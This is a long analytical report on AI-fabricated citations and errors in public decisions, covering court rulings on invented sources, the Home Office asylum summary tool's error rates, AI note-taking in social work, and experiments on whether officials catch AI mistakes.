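Since 2010 the US Congress has funded grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services chooses the recipients and sets the terms in notices of funding opportunity. In June 2026 it issued notices that required recipients to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later it ended nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

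The notices cited public health studies on body literacy. In a declaration for the challengers, Kate Talmor said that five of the seven articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

Judge Christopher Cooper mentioned these citations only briefly in a 61-page opinion. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must act reasonably and reasonably explain its actions, and a court can set aside action that is "arbitrary and capricious". Cooper thought the policy would probably fail this test for several reasons. The department had told recipients not to "normalise" sexual activity among minors without defining the term. It had required all recipients to teach abstinence, even though there was unrebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective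 and Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence teaching. It had also changed its policy sharply without acknowledging or explaining the change.

The result would very likely have been the same without the bad citations. By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to programmes that repeat something already proven to work. In its own notice, the department conceded a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and the challengers gave evidence that no existing curriculum centred on it and met the other terms. Seven sound citations might have helped the department a little, but they would not have provided a tested programme to repeat.

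On 19 August Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the department from applying the new policy while the case continues. He described his conclusions as tentative. The counties could again compete for new money on roughly the old terms, but Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so.

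### A disciplinary hearing in South Africa

Matjhabeng, a South African municipality, charged three employees with misconduct and appointed a chairperson to hear the charges. He gave a ruling in June 2026. The employees said that it cited only one case correctly, and that the rest either did not exist or did not support his points. They asked him to explain the citations, and he did not.

The municipality replied that the chairperson might have meant to cite other cases and that the principles in his ruling were sound anyway. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that Judge K. Allen-Yaman of the Labour Court rejected this argument. She found prima facie evidence (evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted) that the chairperson had not properly applied his mind to the legal issues. She also noted the Indian Supreme Court's judgment, issued only weeks earlier.

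In July she paused the hearing until another court proceeding could decide whether his rulings were lawful. This was unusual, but without the pause the employees would have had to keep appearing before someone whose judgment was already in serious doubt, and everyone might have had to start again later. The misconduct charges remain, and the rulings were not yet void.

### Evidence that AI was the source

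No official in these cases is reported to have handed over the original exchange with an AI model, so the evidence of AI use is mostly indirect.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Other defects that supported the result |
|---|---|---|
| Neill-Fraser | The state accepted that the authorities were "likely" AI-generated; her lawyer said the secretary had used AI | Lack of procedural fairness; unreasonable and uncertain conditions |
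| KMG Wires | The judges inferred it; the department admitted only that the judgments could not be found | Ignored evidence; no warning or calculation for the larger addition |
| Singh | Singh's lawyer thought it probable, and the judges treated the material as AI-generated | None |
| Hennepin County | The judge saw a typical sign of it in the citations | Vague terms; contrary evidence; unexplained change of policy |
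| Matjhabeng | The judge left the question open | None reported |

The Tasmanian state's concession comes closest to an admission, but it is qualified by the word "likely". The inference that AI produced a citation is strong where the citation has a plausible name, volume and page number but matches no real source, as with three of the six in *Singh*. It is weaker for the three American references whose titles resembled real articles, because a careless person working from memory could also have put them in the wrong journals.

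Judges disagree somewhat about whether the source of a false citation matters. The Bombay and Tasmanian courts could reach their results without knowing it. Allen-Yaman said that the chairperson's ruling "cannot stand" if an AI assistant generated the citations. If he had made the errors himself, his failure to explain them would still count against him, but she did not say that the ruling would automatically fall. The Indian Supreme Court's rule also targets "fake or hallucinated" precedents. Misremembering a page number presumably does not trigger it, but attributing an imagined paragraph to a real case might, whether or not the tribunal member used software.

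This relies heavily on a fact that the affected person would struggle to prove. They can show that a cited judgment is missing from the law reports, but they cannot search the official's computer. The Bombay judges' approach seems better, since an official who relies on a judgment should be able to say where it came from.

### Why an invented source makes a decision unlawful

Procedural fairness was the most important ground in the Tasmanian and Bombay cases. A person cannot answer a supposed precedent that first appears in the final decision or in an internal document that nobody has shown her. But this ground depends on what the authority disclosed. If the tax office had sent KMG the three false citations a month in advance and KMG had failed to check them, its complaint about them would have been weaker.

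When courts review a decision for unreasonableness, or under the similar American standard of arbitrary and capricious action, they examine the support for it. An article that does not exist provides no support. But judges also consider the rest of the record, so they may still uphold a decision that cites a false source if the other evidence is good. In Hennepin County, the rest of the record further weakened the department's case.

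The South African case was decided on a different principle, that an official must actually think about the question. Someone who cites a judgment that does not exist cannot have read it, which raises doubts about the other reasons for the decision as well. If the chairperson did not read the cases he cited, he may not have read the employees' submissions either.

Among these cases, only the Indian Supreme Court has treated fabrication as enough by itself to void a decision. It said that fabricated material destroys the integrity of adjudication even when the result might be correct. The rule is narrower than its language suggests. The court voided tribunal decisions, and it is less certain that the rule covers an ordinary official who cites a false study in a policy paper. The judges also said that their ruling was about material presented "as if it were a court precedent".

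An invented fact about a person therefore falls outside the rule as they stated it. The false note about Joan Pettifer's shifts at her brother's café would harm her far more than a fictional tribunal ruling in the last paragraph of the refusal. But she would first have to find the note, and then challenge it on the older grounds by showing that the department had not given her a fair chance to answer it or had no real evidence for it. In all five cases, the challengers' side raised the problem.

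### Whether a false citation can be harmless

Suppose a department refuses a claimant a benefit because her payslips show that she earns more than the legal limit, but its letter also cites an invented tribunal ruling. If a court cancels the refusal, the department will refuse her again in a new letter that leaves out the ruling. She will have lost several months and perhaps some legal fees, and an official will have spent time on her file that could have gone to another claimant's.

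Many legal systems allow this argument. American courts reviewing federal agencies must take account of whether an error was prejudicial. English courts must generally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The Indian tax office and Matjhabeng both failed to persuade the judges with versions of the argument. The tax office said that its assessment was correct on the merits, and Matjhabeng said that the chairperson's principles were sound.

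The bank in *Singh* had a better case than either of them. Essel's deed of guarantee was real, and the appellate tribunal had quoted a clause saying that the guarantee would survive a merger. The appellate tribunal also said that the company had not denied the debt or the default. These points support the view that the six precedents were unnecessary to the result and the bank should have kept its victory. But Singh also argued that a later loan letter had dropped the guarantee by failing to mention it, and the merger clause is a less obvious answer to that. The first tribunal had referred to the fabricated precedents in holding that the guarantee still existed, and it is hard to be confident that it would have reached the same conclusion after reading real ones.

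The main reply to the harmless-error argument is that nobody can tell what weight the false source had. Written reasons are normally the best evidence of why an official decided as she did. But if she cites a judgment she has not read, her written reasons are at least partly fictional, so they are poor evidence that her other reasons were enough. Asking her afterwards is not much better, because she has a strong incentive to say that the citation made no difference, as West Midlands Police did about the football match.

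The reply is much stronger for some decisions than for others. In the payslip example, a court can compare the earnings with the limit without knowing what the official was thinking. But the parole board had wide discretion over a sensitive choice between a prisoner's speech and a family's distress. Its members might have imposed the same ban without Hancock's document, or they might have hesitated if they had known that he had no real example of another authority doing so. The reports establish that the document influenced them at least in part, but there is no way to test what they would have decided without it.

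KMG's assessment lies somewhere in between. A court could decide for itself whether Indian law allows the tax office to count a loan's opening balance, regardless of the officer's state of mind. But it could not work out how much of the 226.6 million rupees depended on that question, because the officer had never shown his calculation. The fabricated source was attached to about 91% of the increase in KMG's income, yet the department described including it as an error it had corrected.

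American courts review the reasons an agency gave when it acted, not better ones its lawyers think of later. At the hearing in Hennepin County, the government's lawyer suggested that not every programme would have to teach abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper would not consider this softer version for that reason. The same principle should prevent an authority from replacing an invented study with a real one after someone complains.

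A court could reasonably call a false citation harmless when the result follows from a fixed rule and undisputed facts. Where the official had to exercise judgment, the authority should have to show that its remaining reasons were genuine and sufficient at the time. This approach would be more lenient than the Indian rule, but it would leave judges with some hard cases, since most officials mix rules and judgment in the same decision.

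The Indian rule is easier to apply and gives tribunals a strong reason to check their sources, but it can harm someone who did nothing wrong. The bank had not supplied the fake precedents, yet it lost its decision nearly two years after the first tribunal issued it. Similarly, if a tribunal correctly awarded a benefit claimant a payment but cited one invented case in its reasons, the department could ask a court to declare that she has no award.

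## Error rates and staff accounts from tools in use

Complaints and lawsuits involve errors that somebody has found, so measuring an error rate means checking a batch of output that nobody has complained about. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has done this twice for a tool that summarises asylum interviews, in a 2024 pilot and then on a small scale after the tool went into general use in April 2026. For AI note-taking in social work, the main evidence is what staff have told researchers.

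### The Home Office pilots of 2024

People who claim asylum in Britain usually have a long interview about why they fear going home, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. A caseworker, whom the Home Office calls a decision-maker, weighs the transcript with the other evidence and grants or refuses the claim. The department tested two tools to speed this up. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions using the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country.

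According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), two offices tried the summary tool in two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used it and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. In two other offices, 50 decision-makers logged 270 cases with the search tool, and 30 colleagues logged 214 without it.

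Decision-makers with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The two averages add up to an hour, which is presumably why the government announced that AI could save "up to an hour per case", as quoted in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. But the averages come from different staff in different offices, who reported their own times.

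Technical specialists, who oversee the quality of casework, checked each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it. They rejected 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and decision-makers handled those cases in the usual way. For the 334 logged cases, that rate would mean about 30 rejected summaries.

This figure does not show how often the tool fabricated information, because a summary that invented an arrest would have counted the same as one that left out a real arrest. The Home Office published no breakdown of the errors and did not say how serious they were.

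Because of the screening, the department's other findings cover only summaries that a specialist had already passed. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in them. That figure appears to come from a survey that 26 people answered, so it would represent six people. Only six of the 45 users in the second phase answered their survey, and the department left those answers out. The minister then responsible repeated the 23% in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). Critics of the tools also cite it, including Alsherif and Deen (2026) in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, but six people are too few to support much of an argument on either side.

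The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from each group. Similar proportions met its standards, and reviewers did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that a specialist has read first, but it is weak evidence about those that no specialist has checked. The department did not publish the size of the sample either. If one decision in 50 repeated a false statement from a summary, a sample of 30 would contain no such decision more often than not.

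Staff complained less about errors than about the lack of references to the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result, and only 42% of those surveyed thought the summary gave the right amount of information. Page references would also have let staff check a doubtful sentence in seconds.

### The summary tool in general use

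The Home Office's evaluators recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards. The department gave the search tool to all its asylum offices by July 2025 and put the summary tool into operation on 27 April 2026.

Three days before that, an MP had asked how the department kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris answered on 28 April that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention anyone reading the summaries before caseworkers did. So the screening of every summary seems to have ended with the pilot, and the caseworker now seems to be the first person to see most of them.

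The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, spent six months collecting information about them with the help of two MPs. Specialists checked a sample of 203 summaries between April and July 2026, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), citing the department's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that 139 summaries passed the first review and 45 failed. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them failed the second review.

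| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would likely be between 16% and 28% on the first review, or between 10% and 20% after the second. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9%, but the two tests were different. In the pilot, missing information was enough to reject a summary. Specialists now score a summary for relevance, which includes whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail it. The newer test is more lenient in that respect, yet the failure rate still went up. However, a reviewer can now fail a summary for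 not being useful, which might cover faults that the pilot's reviewers would have let through. The 9% was a poor forecast of what specialists would find later, but it is hard to say whether the tool got worse, the cases got harder or the reviewers got stricter.

The campaigners' best-known figure, that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, is probably too low. It comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Illingworth explains that the calculation multiplies an average of 17,515 cases a month by four months and assumes one summary per case, which gives about 70,000 summaries. But the tool went into operation at the end of April, so it had been running for little more than three months. The Home Office may also have counted a claim again each time someone handled it. Its whole queue of claims awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025,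 so 70,000 new summaries by July seems high. The Home Office has not disclosed the real number. If it were 20,000, specialists would have checked 1% of the summaries, and the rest would still have gone to caseworkers unchecked.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, they reported about one in every 430 of the bad ones. Perhaps they noticed many more and worked around them, because a caseworker who has already spotted an error while reading the transcript gains nothing by reporting it.

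The search tool gets less scrutiny. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped. The department could resume testing fairly easily, since it logs every question staff put to the tool, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should write a summary. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upheld the Home Office's refusal to release further information about how it had evaluated the pilots. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records that the regulator accepted that the material concerned the formulation of government policy and that some of it had been provided in confidence. According to the Open Rights Group, both tools run on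 OpenAI's GPT-4o. A newer model might write better summaries, but the Home Office would have to repeat its checks to find out.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes a case and that decision-makers still read everything. Illingworth thinks these claims conflict. The pilot measured the time staff spent reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that staff read the summary instead of the transcript.

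This objection is good but a little too strong. Some pilot users called the summary a refresher. A decision-maker who returns to a case after several weeks may read the transcript faster if she already knows what the claim is about. She could save some time this way without skipping a page, though perhaps not a third. The Home Office asked staff how long they took but did not measure how much of the transcript they read, so it can't tell whether they read faster or skipped parts.

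The difference matters because the department relies on caseworkers reading the source in full as its main safeguard. Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers have no duty to compare the summary with its source. A decision-maker who reads all 50 pages will probably notice that an arrest mentioned in the summary is not in the source. If she reads the summary, looks up the passages it led her to expect and skims the rest, she will probably notice a false claim about those passages but miss anything the summary omitted from the rest. In interviews, no pilot user thought the summary had influenced their decision, but people are poor judges of this, and a caseworker who believed a false claim from a summary would have no reason to suspect it.

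The Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. It calculated that the monthly number of asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing, priorities and the size of the queue all changed over the same period. But the minutes saved in the pilot are not yet visible in the department's overall figures.

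### Unapproved tools in asylum offices

AI text can also reach an asylum file through tools other than the official summary tool. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey of decision-makers carried out in the summer of 2025 by inspectors working for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Of the 252 who answered questions about AI, 95 had used the official search tool in interviews or decisions, and six had used the summary tool, which was not yet in general use. Another 38, or 15%, said they had used "other AI tools".

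The Home Office does not allow staff to use Microsoft Copilot for asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these instances. Tuckett does not say how many letters were involved or whether any contained errors. A decision letter gives the official reasons for refusing or granting asylum, so a fabrication in one would already be in the signed record.

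The 15% is a rough guide at best. The department had something like 2,000 decision-makers, going by Tuckett's staff turnover figures, so perhaps one in eight answered the survey. Some may have kept quiet about breaking a rule, even in a survey run by inspectors. Others may have used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding a synonym. The survey is still better evidence than the Victorian child protection department's search of a year of case files for prose that sounded like ChatGPT, because the inspectors asked the people who had done the writing.

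They also asked whether the AI tools gave accurate and relevant information. Of the 138 who expressed a view, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 55 of 137 said the tools had made them more productive and efficient, and 38 said they had not. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the search tool's average saving of 37 minutes per case. Inspectors did not ask how often staff checked the output against its source.

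The survey suggests that many would struggle to find the time. About 84% of respondents thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. More than three quarters thought the two-hour interview target was too short. Decision-makers who left the job typically did so after about 11 months, so many of those reading AI summaries will have read few transcripts without them.

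Tuckett's findings on ordinary casework are also relevant to the pilot. Inspectors calculated that in the year to October 2025, only 54% of sampled decisions met the department's quality standard, against a target of 75%. Reviewers judged that another 40% were unsatisfactory but reached the right outcome, and that 6% were probably wrong. Almost none of these decisions can have involved the summary tool. Even an imperfect summary might therefore help a hurried novice who would otherwise misremember the transcript, and a fair evaluation would have to allow for that.

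The same figures show that the department's routine quality checks could reveal little about AI errors. Its analysts put the share of satisfactory decisions in that year at 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two numbers. With an eight-point gap between them, a rise of two or three points in bad decisions would go unnoticed. Reviewers also grade errors by seriousness, not origin, so their grades don't distinguish a false sentence copied from an AI summary from a caseworker's own mistake. The department had meanwhile cut its routine sampling target from 3.5% of decisions to 2%.

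Appeals might have filled some of the gap, because a refused claimant can tell a tribunal that she never said what the letter attributes to her. But the Home Office had changed its case management system and could no longer send its asylum offices data on how their decisions fared on appeal. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without this data, a caseworker who had put a false statement in a refusal letter might never learn that a judge had rejected it.

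### AI notes in social work

Social workers use AI at an earlier stage, when a tool records a home visit or meeting, transcribes it and drafts a case note or assessment. According to *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025), several products do this, including Magic Notes, made by the company Beam, and Minute, which the government developed for councils. The charity CARE (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation where Parker works, found that 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care.

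The institute published its study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written the week after the study was published, argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care.

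The interviewees also described errors, which in CARE's account included "gibberish", false details and mistaken warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts. Gibberish in a care record is mostly a nuisance because the next reader can see it is wrong, but a false warning about suicide is easy to believe. A colleague who reads it a year later can't safely dismiss it as a software error, and she may raise it with a doctor or consider it when deciding whether someone can look after a child.

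The social worker who held the conversation is much better placed to catch such an error than an asylum caseworker with somebody else's transcript, because she knows whether anyone mentioned suicide. But she will remember less if she reviews the draft several days and a dozen visits later, and a colleague who takes over the note has no memory of the conversation to check it against. Parker warns of serious consequences if staff do not review the output properly.

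Social workers did not agree on what a proper review involves. The institute found that they "assume full responsibility" for the tools, but that their views of the tools' reliability and of the human in the loop "vary significantly", as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. One might replay parts of the recording and another might skim the draft for anything odd, and both could sincerely say that a human had checked it. A manager who saw only the finished notes would have trouble telling how each had been checked.

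Social workers arguably should not carry all of this responsibility, because the council chooses the tool, sets caseloads and makes any rules for checking. The privacy commissioner in the Victorian case held the department responsible for a similar reason. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Government Technology reports that councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care. A social worker may therefore accept full responsibility for a tool when the council never found out how often it invents things.

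The study can't supply that number either, because nobody counted the notes and interviewees can describe only the errors they noticed. Joan Pettifer's caseworker never noticed the café, so if she had taken part, she would have said that the tool worked well. Careful checkers will tend to report more errors than careless ones who use the same tool, so if a council's staff have no complaints, the tool might be excellent or the staff might not read the drafts. Interviews are still good for learning how an error arises, what staff do when they see one and why a busy person might skip the check.

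### Counting errors in signed records

None of this evidence shows how many false statements end up in signed decisions. The Home Office has a failure rate for summaries, but a bad summary does no harm if the decision-maker ignores it and relies on the transcript. If a tool gets 20% of its summaries wrong and staff correct 19 out of 20 of those, errors remain in 1% of cases. Errors remain in 2.5% of cases with a tool that gets only 5% wrong if staff correct just half of them, so an office that compared only the drafts would choose the tool that leaves more errors.

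To measure how often errors reach signed decisions, reviewers would have to trace each factual statement in a decision back to the interview and read the whole transcript for important facts that the decision leaves out. For each error, they would record whether it was a fabrication, a misreading or an omission, whether it was already in the AI summary, and whether it could have affected the result. They would need to do the same for decisions made without AI, ideally without knowing which were which, because people also put false statements in files.

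The Home Office could do this now. It has the transcripts, specialists who know the work, and thousands of decisions from before April 2026 for comparison. Pilot staff without the tool took about 72 minutes to review a transcript, so reading the transcripts for 200 decisions of each kind would take around 480 hours, plus the time to check the decisions. If the summary tool saves 23 minutes a case, it would save 480 hours over about 1,250 cases.

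## Experiments on whether officials catch errors

A department needs to know what share of its AI tool's errors its staff correct, as well as how many errors the tool makes. Experiments can measure that share because researchers plant the errors and so know when a reviewer has missed one. Most of the reviewers so far have been online workers, students or charity staff. The few studies of serving officials are more reassuring, but most of them did not test whether officials notice a false statement.

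### Studies of officials

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software. People follow bad advice, or they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A caseworker who copies Joan Pettifer's imaginary café job into a refusal letter makes the first kind. The second kind occurs if the summary omits that Pettifer cannot sit for more than twenty minutes and the caseworker never finds out. Experimenters have mostly studied the first kind.

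Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc distinguished between accepting advice blindly and accepting it selectively, by following it more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

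A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

"No automation bias" here means only that participants did not trust a machine's advice more than a person's. They could have trusted both far too much and produced the same result. A department deciding whether to buy a tool needs to compare staff who receive advice with staff who work without any. Selective acceptance would still be a serious problem for human checking, because reviewers would be least likely to catch errors that fit what they already believe. Most of the false claims in the West Midlands police report were errors of this kind.

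A software fault provided a more natural test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about suspected child abuse see a computed risk score. The fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is good evidence that officials can resist a machine's mistakes in real work. But the screeners could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, while an official who knows a claimant only through an AI summary has nothing to compare it with.

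*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado, the closest study to everyday benefits work. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims prepared 788 sets of follow-up questions to claimants and employers, using real past cases. They alternated weekly between working alone and editing a language model's drafts. Quality reviewers, who didn't know how each set had been written, found the assisted sets no better on average. The model saved four seconds per case, which was not statistically significant. All eight officials still rated it useful.

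The officials left the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of automation bias. But they had not planted any errors, so they could not tell whether officials left a draft alone because it was good or because they had not read it closely. Mistakes in questions are also fairly safe, because the person who receives the letter can correct them. If a letter asks Pettifer how many mornings she works at her brother's café and he doesn't have one, she can say so in her reply.

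### One experiment, step by step

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how bad advice affects accuracy. The subjects were 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that state benefits offices make. Professional auditors of food stamp cases checked the questions, and at least two verified each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 can, but a younger client with no legal disability cannot.

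Next, the researchers ran language models on each question many times. They kept the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one, if there was one. This gave them a right and a wrong suggestion for the same question, both in the style of a real chatbot.

The researchers then assigned the caseworkers at random. A control group of 31 answered 45 questions with no suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The share of wrong suggestions ranged from 0% to 47%, depending on the caseworker. The researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other chatbots.

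The same question could therefore come with a correct suggestion for some caseworkers, a wrong one for others and none for the rest. Automation bias here is the drop in correct answers when caseworkers see a wrong suggestion instead of none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
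|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about half overall. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own, it cut accuracy by more, from 75% to 30%. This fall is probably somewhat exaggerated, because only four questions were easy and the researchers classified them by how well the control group had done. The difference between 85% with a right suggestion and 30% with a wrong one does not have this problem, and it is very large.

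The suggestions still helped on average. Across all 45 questions, caseworkers with a chatbot scored 70%, compared with 49% for the control group. The least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score by 8 percentage points, and the most accurate raised it by 27. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which also covers a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, reports an average improvement of 40%, which is a relative increase rather than one in percentage points.

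Judging by the figures in the table, a chatbot's value depends heavily on how much its user already knows. For caseworkers to do as well with a chatbot as they did alone, it would have to be right about 17% of the time on the hard questions and about 81% of the time on the easy ones. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the questions correctly. State eligibility officials have more training than these caseworkers and cover fewer programmes, so they would presumably find more of the questions easy. A mediocre tool that helped a charity's generalist could therefore make state officials less accurate.

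Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Caseworkers said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers not using good advice the bigger problem as chatbots improve. They may be right for claimants as a group, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether it came from a chatbot or a caseworker. But a department that relies on staff to filter out a tool's errors needs them to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and these caseworkers mostly could not.

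### Which errors reviewers notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in a larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, that people catch some kinds of error much more often than others. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim the researchers had written, such as that a company's emissions in one category were 533 in 2020, "according to the AI". After three opening claims, each worker checked seven more, four of which were wrong.

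Workers caught 82% of errors in which a number in the claim was garbled, for instance with two digits confused. These errors are the experiment's nearest equivalent to fabricated output. Workers caught about 77% of errors in which the number was real but belonged to another year or category, and 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the rules for which emissions count.

Workers let through 18% of the garbled numbers, even though the source was on the same screen, they had no other job to do, and they were asked directly whether the claim was correct. Checking is harder for an asylum caseworker, who may have to search a transcript of more than 50 pages for the passage behind one sentence in a summary, and whom no one has asked to check that sentence in particular.

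The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without AI claims, so it cannot show whether the claims made people less accurate than working alone. Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct claims.

### Trials of remedies

Home Office staff wanted their summaries to include references to the transcript, and links to the source passage are probably the most obvious remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A good link should make checking that easy, but direct tests are scarce. In one experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated ten statements about data that came with citations, code snippets or neither. All ten statements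 were correct, so the experiment could test whether citations increased trust but not whether they helped people catch errors. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

Explanations of AI advice can make decisions less accurate when people can't easily check them. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points but make the AI's errors more damaging. That could be a reasonable trade in a clinic, but it is less attractive as a defence against fabrication, because a language model can write a fluent explanation for something that never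 happened.

Uncertainty flags have a similar weakness. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is sensible if the confidence is deserved, since it leaves more time for doubtful cases. But if a tool is confident about an invented medical report, the flag discourages the reviewer from checking it. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated how good their own information was.

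Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It would suit work where the AI gives advice better than work where it writes summaries. An official could record a provisional view on a benefit claim before asking a model for advice. But to form a view of an interview before reading a summary of it, she would have to read the transcript, and the summary would then save her very little time.

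Evidence that warnings help is weak. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found only limited benefits, and that a warning may also make people distrust good suggestions. Beck and colleagues tried something like a practical demonstration, making the first three claims either all correct or all wrong. Workers who saw three wrong claims were not noticeably more careful with the next seven, perhaps because some never noticed the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system, which training might do. None of these experiments measured how much a training course improves officials' checking.

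A bonus did not improve accuracy either. Beck's team offered half the workers the chance of an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but the sum was small, and the workers may already have been trying their best. Another change had a slight effect. When workers had to supply the correct figure each time they rejected a claim, they rejected fewer claims, both correct and incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. An official form that requires a written justification for changing AI text, but not for accepting it, could discourage corrections in the same way.

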